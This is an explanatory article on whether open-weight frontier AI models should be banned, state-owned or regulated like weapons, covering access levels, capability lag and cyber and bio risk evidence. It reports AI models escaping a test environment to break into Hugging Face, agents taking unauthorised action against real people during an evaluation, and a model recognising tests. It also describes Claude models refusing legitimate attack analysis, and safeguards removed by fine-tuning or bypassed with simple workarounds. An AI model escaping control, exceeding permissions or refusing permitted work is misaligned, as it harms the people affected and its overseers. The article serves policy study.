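# Restricting open-weight frontier AI models: weapons-style regulation, state ownership and limited access

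## What is an open-weight model, and what changes once its weights are published?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and everyone else uses the model through servers run by the developer or a partner.

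Until recently the distinction mattered mostly to programmers and licensing lawyers. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and models of both kinds could build working cyberattacks without human help. Some people conclude that developers should never publish the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. They would reserve such models for the state or regulate them like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Opponents answer that the rules would fail, or would give a few firms and officials too much power. Both positions depend on what a downloaded model is and what its developer gives up by publishing it.

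### Weights, training and running a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is at bottom an enormous collection of numbers. During training, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. Much of what the model has learned sits in them. ("Parameters" means nearly the same thing, and people use the two words interchangeably.)

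To run the model, software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through the weights and produces an answer one token at a time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only an estimated 50 billion of them for any one token, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. All the parameters still have to be held in memory, so K3 needs data-centre hardware rather than a laptop. Anyone with the weights and that hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

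Developers usually train a model further after its first long training run. This further training, called fine-tuning, can add skills or change behaviour. It is also one way developers add safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Distillation needs only the outputs, so keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent it.

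### The range of access

The most restricted models run only inside the company that developed them. Under controlled access, which is less restrictive, chosen or identified users can work with the model, but the provider keeps the weights and can cut users off. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders this kind of access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Most commercial models are less restricted still. Paying customers can use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

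Models with published weights differ in how freely people can use them, because their licences differ. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who builds such models, divides the licences into permissive and custom ones. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Custom licences add conditions. Moonshot asks companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold, and Z.ai requires a security review of users above $10 billion. Courts have not yet tested most of these terms.

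Full open source, the most open kind of release, means publishing the training data and code along with the weights, so that outsiders can study or repeat the whole process. The research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo models this way. Hardly any prominent release goes this far. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can therefore inspect every weight in an open-weight model and still not know what data it was trained on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

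Developers often move along this range in stages. In a staged release, a developer widens access as evidence about risk comes in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights the same month. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), published the same day as the API release. Twelve days is little time to learn about a model's risks before publishing its weights, the only stage a developer cannot reverse.

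### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users, repair safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

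When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer cannot monitor its use because no data is sent back. Other companies may host the same weights with their own logs and filters, but those protections apply only to their services, so a user can avoid them by switching to another host or renting hardware.

Safeguards trained into a model remain in its published weights, but AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and testers got past the refusals after a few repeated attempts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hostile prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who host the model themselves can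 get round its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

A developer cannot recall published weights. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it cannot delete or correct copies on private systems. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the version with that ability stays in circulation alongside any repaired one. Wrongly publishing a model therefore cannot be undone, whereas a developer who wrongly withholds one can still publish it later, although whatever good it would have done in the meantime is lost.

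Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy depend on there being a small number of companies on whose platforms someone can intervene, and that this no longer holds once a model as strong as Kimi K3 is published. Anthropic competes with the publishers of open weights, but the point holds regardless of who makes it. Clark also expects wide benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

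### What users gain

Users gain much of the control that the developer loses. AISI, which also warns of the risks, lists the main benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data back to the provider, which matters to anyone handling medical records or trade secrets. It can adapt the model to a particular task. It can also rely on its downloaded copy staying the same, whereas the supplier of a closed model can change or retire it.

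Running a model locally also removes network delay and the need for a connection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which cannot tolerate a delay of even tens of milliseconds. Mozilla points to farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, and to a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. However, models small enough to run on a phone are far less capable than frontier models, so a rule confined to frontier models might not affect them. The benefits at stake in a ban on open-weight frontier models are narrower: private use of the strongest systems, research on them, price competition, and less dependence on a handful of suppliers.

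Open-weight models can be cheaper to use, but the saving varies. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 in usage fees with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. The saving is smaller among the most capable models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that completing a standard set of tests cost $0.95 per task with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. Users who host a model themselves also pay for the machines and staff. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers named infrastructure costs more often than any other obstacle.

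Researchers need weights for work that no hosted service allows, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer. AISI says some of its safety research depends on them. Security staff also need open-weight models when hosted ones refuse to help analyse an attack. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to do the work, as Brookings recounts.

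A company may publish weights for commercial reasons. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets such a company spread its model through other firms' data centres while still selling access itself. US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or knowledge go abroad, have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks this makes publishing weights more attractive but does not fully explain why the laboratories do it.

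### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 in August. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. Three years earlier, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 was far behind OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 39.9 against 75.7 on a set of tests from that period, according to SemiAnalysis.

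The most recent overall estimate is by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177, or about three and six months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

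Estimates of the lag are longer in cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. On the one it describes most fully, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3.

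These numbers conflict less than they seem to. They differ partly because they measure the lag to different dates. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. Epoch AI counts back from October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) show in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), but its weights had been public since August. Counted to August, the lag is roughly four or five months, which is within AISI's range. Raschka's figure also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger model.

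The measured gap also depends on what the test covers. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general measure, but a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. Some developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, and Clark suspects this of K3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, offers some support for that suspicion. It found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests whose contents are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. If tuning explains that difference, the public indexes overstate open models' capabilities.

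These estimates exclude models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between open-weight models and the true frontier is longer by an unknown amount. The most useful measure for policy is probably the release-to-release gap in cybersecurity, because it shows how long defenders have between the first appearance of a dangerous skill and its appearance in a model anyone can download. That gap was still about five months at the end of 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro, downloadable since November, performs about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June.

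In April, Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too risky for general release and chose who could use it. Seven months later, Moonshot published a model's weights, after which nobody could control who used it. By then the US government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, but it remains unsettled who may hold a model that is dangerous enough.

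## What dangers do the proposed restrictions aim at, and how strong is the evidence?

People who oppose releasing frontier model weights to the public mostly fear that a downloaded model could carry out serious cyberattacks, act against the wishes of the people running it, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because testers can have a model attack a simulated network and count how often it gets in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pandemic virus, so researchers study safer substitutes. Research on open-weight models that disobey their users has barely started.

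### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools such as web search. For example, a model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little danger if an encyclopaedia already explains it.

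To estimate how much risk open models add for one kind of misuse, an analyst first names the likely attackers and their methods. The analyst then establishes how much of the harm happens without open models and which defences already limit it, gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The dangers might still be real, but those studies alone don't show how much open models contribute to them.

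When they applied the method themselves in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, partly because hackers already had good tools for it. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image model to a chosen victim and run it on a phone. Most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

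The answer also depends on what the new open-weight model is compared with. It may add a great deal to what web search offers. It adds less to a closed model that anyone can pay to use, mainly the help that the closed provider would have blocked. It may add almost nothing to the best open-weight model already in circulation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's own open-weight release, points out a weakness in this last comparison. If each release adds only a little to the one before, every release looks acceptable, and the public still ends up with something very dangerous. The paper recommends considering absolute risk as well.

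Developers can also disagree about marginal risk because they have different attackers in mind. A model may help a novice but be useless to a state laboratory, or save a trained team months of work but confuse a novice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often don't state which attackers they assume. Even a sound estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

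### Whether safeguards survive publication

An open-weight model is more dangerous than an equally capable closed model mainly because users can remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it tested how much protection would remain if someone tried to do this. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After they trained the larger gpt-oss model further, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

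Newer models' safeguards can still be bypassed. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and on up to 99.4% once they used a simple workaround. Closed models' safeguards fail too, as Kapoor and colleagues note, so a fair comparison should not treat closed models as secure. However, a closed model's provider can fix the failure for every user, which an open-weight model's developer cannot do.

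Some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that attackers have less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

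OpenAI had tried a milder version with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous text and roughly halving the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biological skill. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can still learn a subject from half the material.

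Nobody has shown that strict filtering works at the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may be better at piecing together what the filter removed. Filtering offers some hope against biological misuse, if developers choose to do it, but much less against cyberattacks. A developer can remove texts on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3* (2026) when discussing reports that K3 was oddly weak at security tasks given how well it programs.

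### Biological and chemical weapons

The most common fear is that a model will help a novice do work that now takes years of training. Someone running downloaded weights gets that help without a provider screening their requests or banning them, so the added danger from open weights depends on how much an unscreened model would help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists commonly use this virus to deliver genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus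 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that block suspicious requests, so the trial comes close to testing how much an equally capable open-weight model would help.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube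 more helpful than any single AI model.

This is only partly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, since participants received a working laboratory and materials and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A trained biologist might gain more from a model than a novice would, because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

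OpenAI tried to test a worst case for gpt-oss, using written tests instead of a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology material and improved its use of a web browser. The retrained model scored slightly above OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of four biology tests and below it on the others. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

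Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little to what other open-weight models could already do. They compared their specially trained model with rivals that had received no such training, so the rivals' worst case was probably higher than measured, and the added risk smaller. The company was deciding whether to release its own product, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it published enough detail for others to see the test's weaknesses. For example, the training data was small, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for the real task.

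Both studies describe models that are no longer at the frontier. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as having reached the High level in biology. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Mowshowitz reports a preliminary score that put Kimi K3 between Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, on Epoch AI's general index. The public may therefore already be able to download a model that raises the same doubt. But a general score does not measure skill with weapons, and K3 may be weaker or stronger in biology than its overall rank suggests.

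Government testers have published little that would settle the matter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into chemistry, biology and hacking across more than 30 systems. But AISI's published assessments of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro concern hacking. It produced the K3 assessment jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were right.

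Mowshowitz complained in July 2026 that open models were not getting standard biological testing. The closest substitute Mowshowitz found was a computational biology test from OpenAI, on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. That result is evidence of scientific ability, which is also useful for designing medicines.

No published trial has tested whether the strongest models of 2026, open or closed, help people with the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI's safety framework groups them with biological weapons, but the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss concerned biology. More testing would help, though it may never give regulators the assurance they want. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

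### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. They knew of no case in which attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically, and they assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints.

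By July 2026 an open-weight model could complete such an attack alone, at least occasionally. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The evaluators also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into an attack that ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

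By December open-weight models could do more, but so could closed ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks. Each successful attack by the Kimi model cost about $42. AISI also reported in December that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

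| Simulated network | Complete attacks by open-weight models | Complete attacks by closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (July) | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Two strongest models: 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one | Claude Mythos 5: none |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | Claude Mythos 5: none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed attempt |

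One extra success in ten attempts could easily be chance, so these figures do not show that the Kimi model is better than Mythos 5. Nobody was defending the networks, and AISI cautions that success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. The OpenAI models also had their safeguards turned off and, because of a setup error, began with more access than AISI had intended. The simulations measure what a model can do under favourable conditions, not how many criminals will use it or how much damage will follow.

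AISI finds that open-weight models have broadly stayed four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If that lag holds, they would match the best closed models from early December sometime between April and July 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. The lag-based forecast is rough, and a hard step such as Zero Energy could take longer to copy than the average suggests.

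Open weights add less to this danger when a closed provider would have helped the attacker anyway. Security staff and criminals make many of the same requests, and a provider cannot always tell them apart. Refusals also depend heavily on wording. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten practical exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, unmodified, refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. A closed provider could still notice and stop a long series of attacks from one account, and the loss of that safeguard is probably the largest difference that publishing weights makes here. The marginal risk is no longer as low as it looked in 2024, although the actual harm also depends on whether defenders use the same models to repair their systems first.

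### Models that act against their users' wishes

A model can also cause harm that no user intended. It might deceive the people it works for, exceed the permission they gave it, or resist correction. Researchers call this misalignment. Kapoor and colleagues left out its most extreme form, a takeover by AI systems, because their method covers deliberate misuse by people.

A misaligned model stays in circulation once its weights are public, and users who retrain it can make it behave worse than the version the developer tested, whether on purpose or by accident. But outsiders can examine it more closely than any closed model, and may find a fault the developer missed.

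Direct evidence about frontier open-weight models is scarce. Anzen Research, a small independent group, audited Kimi K3 in 2026 because government testers had examined what the model could do but not how it was inclined to behave. It found that misaligned behaviour varied several-fold between two configurations of the model. If that finding holds up, a developer's safety test is a poor guide to how the model will behave once others have configured it. K3 also almost always recognised that it was being tested, even when it behaved well, so its good behaviour in the audit is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. Some of the audit's numbers also reflect filters added by the company hosting the model, so they do not describe the weights alone.

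AI agents have already misbehaved outside controlled conditions. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI models whose weights had not been released broke into Hugging Face. Control over the weights let OpenAI investigate and correct the models afterwards, but it did not prevent the break-in.

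Incidents like that one support the view that the main danger now lies in closed frontier development. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong defended this view in November 2026. New abilities appear first in closed models, as the Zero Energy results show, and laboratories run models internally before outsiders can test them. Open-weight developers follow some months later, when others have had at least some warning.

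How convincing this is depends on the danger. The danger of deliberate misuse grows with the number of people who can use a capable model unsupervised, so publishing weights increases it even when the model is not the strongest available. The danger of misalignment depends more on how capable a model is and how freely it can act, and for now the most capable models are closed. A ban on publishing weights would not address the risk of a model misbehaving inside the company that built it. To address that risk, a government would need rules on who may build or hold such a model.

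## Could frontier models be regulated like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

Governments already control who may make and hold materials that could cause mass deaths. Almost every state has joined treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and national laws add licences, security checks and export controls. People who want to keep the weights of frontier models from the public often cite these regimes as a precedent, but few explain which rules they would copy. The choice matters because inspectors track plutonium differently from chlorine or anthrax, and some of their methods would not work on a computer file.

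### Who makes the comparison and what they ask for

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the best-known version of this comparison. He said that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio ...", an American chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that Hinton wanted a ban on open-source models but thought it was too late to slow AI down in general.

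Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, used the same comparison to reject the argument that openness will make AI safer, as it has often made software safer. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he points out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by arming every country. He accepted that the models of the time probably posed no significant risk, but he was worried about later ones. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has advised the United Nations on AI, called the idea of open-source artificial general intelligence before regulation "really very scary". She was speaking of a hypothetical system able to match people at most intellectual work.

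These remarks express alarm but don't propose a rule. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, a short essay from February 2026 that quotes Hall, cites the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and calls for licensed access, controlled distribution, mandatory evaluation and accountability. It doesn't specify a licensing authority, test or penalty. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, is more specific and proposes outlawing open-weight models that fail a safety assessment.

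The most detailed proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale and inspectors to check where the chips went. They would also have developers guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff. They think keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also think publishing the weights of a model capable of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival state.

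They ask for fewer limits on publication than Hinton does. They want an international agreement against releasing models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. They would make AI developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse rather than license them, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. The Decoder's *Open source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* describes a similar proposal from 2023, which borrows from the law that makes owners of nuclear power stations pay for any damage their plants cause, regardless of fault.

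Arms control specialists have asked for even less. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, think AI is poorly suited to treaties that limit things states can define and count. They want a standing forum where laboratories, governments and weapons experts can agree on restraint before a dangerous ability spreads, and they do not call for a ban on open weights. In April 2026 their institute brought more than 100 experts to a conference in California, which led to seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological security.

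Hardly anyone campaigns openly for such a ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander could not name an organisation that had made it a central aim, while more than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. Nuclear comparisons are much more common than proposals for nuclear-style rules, and people also use them to argue for building AI faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

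### Nuclear weapons: keeping account of the material

In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others soon afterwards as the cost fell. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and their cooperation led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five states that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs. The other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civil nuclear material. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than McNamara feared, though alliances and the difficulty of making fissile material also held the number down.

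The checks resemble a financial audit. Each state has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. For each plant and period, the operator works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors examine accounting records, take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. They can raise the alarm if nobody can account for missing material, without having to prove that it went into a bomb.

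The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing nuclear material matters. This is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, set at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA schedules inspections so that nobody can remove a significant quantity between visits. If it adopted the US figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its members have been reluctant to pay for.

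Even plutonium accounting is imprecise. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* revisits an argument by the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller that the agency cannot meet its own detection goals at such large plants. Inspectors therefore also monitor who enters, what leaves and whether anyone has altered the equipment.

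The accounting equation can reveal a theft of plutonium because the theft leaves a shortage, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file stays in place and the opening and closing stock still match. The copy can also fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes in a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each. The significant quantity of weights is a single copy, because its holder can make any number of others.

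For a closed model, officials could still count the authorised copies and the people with access to them. The developer would declare where it keeps the weights. Inspectors would check access logs, physical security and limits on how much data can leave the servers, and the developer's licence would depend on passing the inspection. Inspections could make theft harder but would reveal a theft only if the logs recorded it. These measures don't apply once a developer has published the weights.

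Regulators would also need a threshold of ability, and the history of the significant quantity suggests it would be hard to change later. An advisory group proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and the IAEA still uses them. An AI threshold would go out of date much sooner. Whether a model meets the virologist standard already depends on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that some models without safeguards had beaten experts on many virology benchmarks, but in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer, leading models gave novices no statistically clear advantage.

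### Chemical weapons: banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, because industry depends on many of them. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose such as manufacturing, medicine or research. The type and amount must also fit that purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

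The convention's members also keep three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where inspectors should look. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the schedules sort chemicals by toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial value. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 includes a mustard gas precursor that ink makers use, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which the plastics industry makes in large quantities. Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also accept checks.

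States declare their facilities, and OPCW inspectors make routine, cooperative visits to confirm that the declarations are accurate. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other state may not refuse. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Members may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with each other, and a non-member that wants Schedule 3 chemicals must certify their end use. Each member must also make it a crime for people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

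Applied to AI, a ban by purpose would leave general models legal but make it a crime to build, adapt or keep one for an attack. A hospital could legally run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a gang that retrained it to hack hospitals would be committing a crime. Laws against hacking and terrorism already prohibit much of this conduct. The rule would help prosecutors, but the police would rarely learn of the crime before the attack, because a private copy sends no data to anyone.

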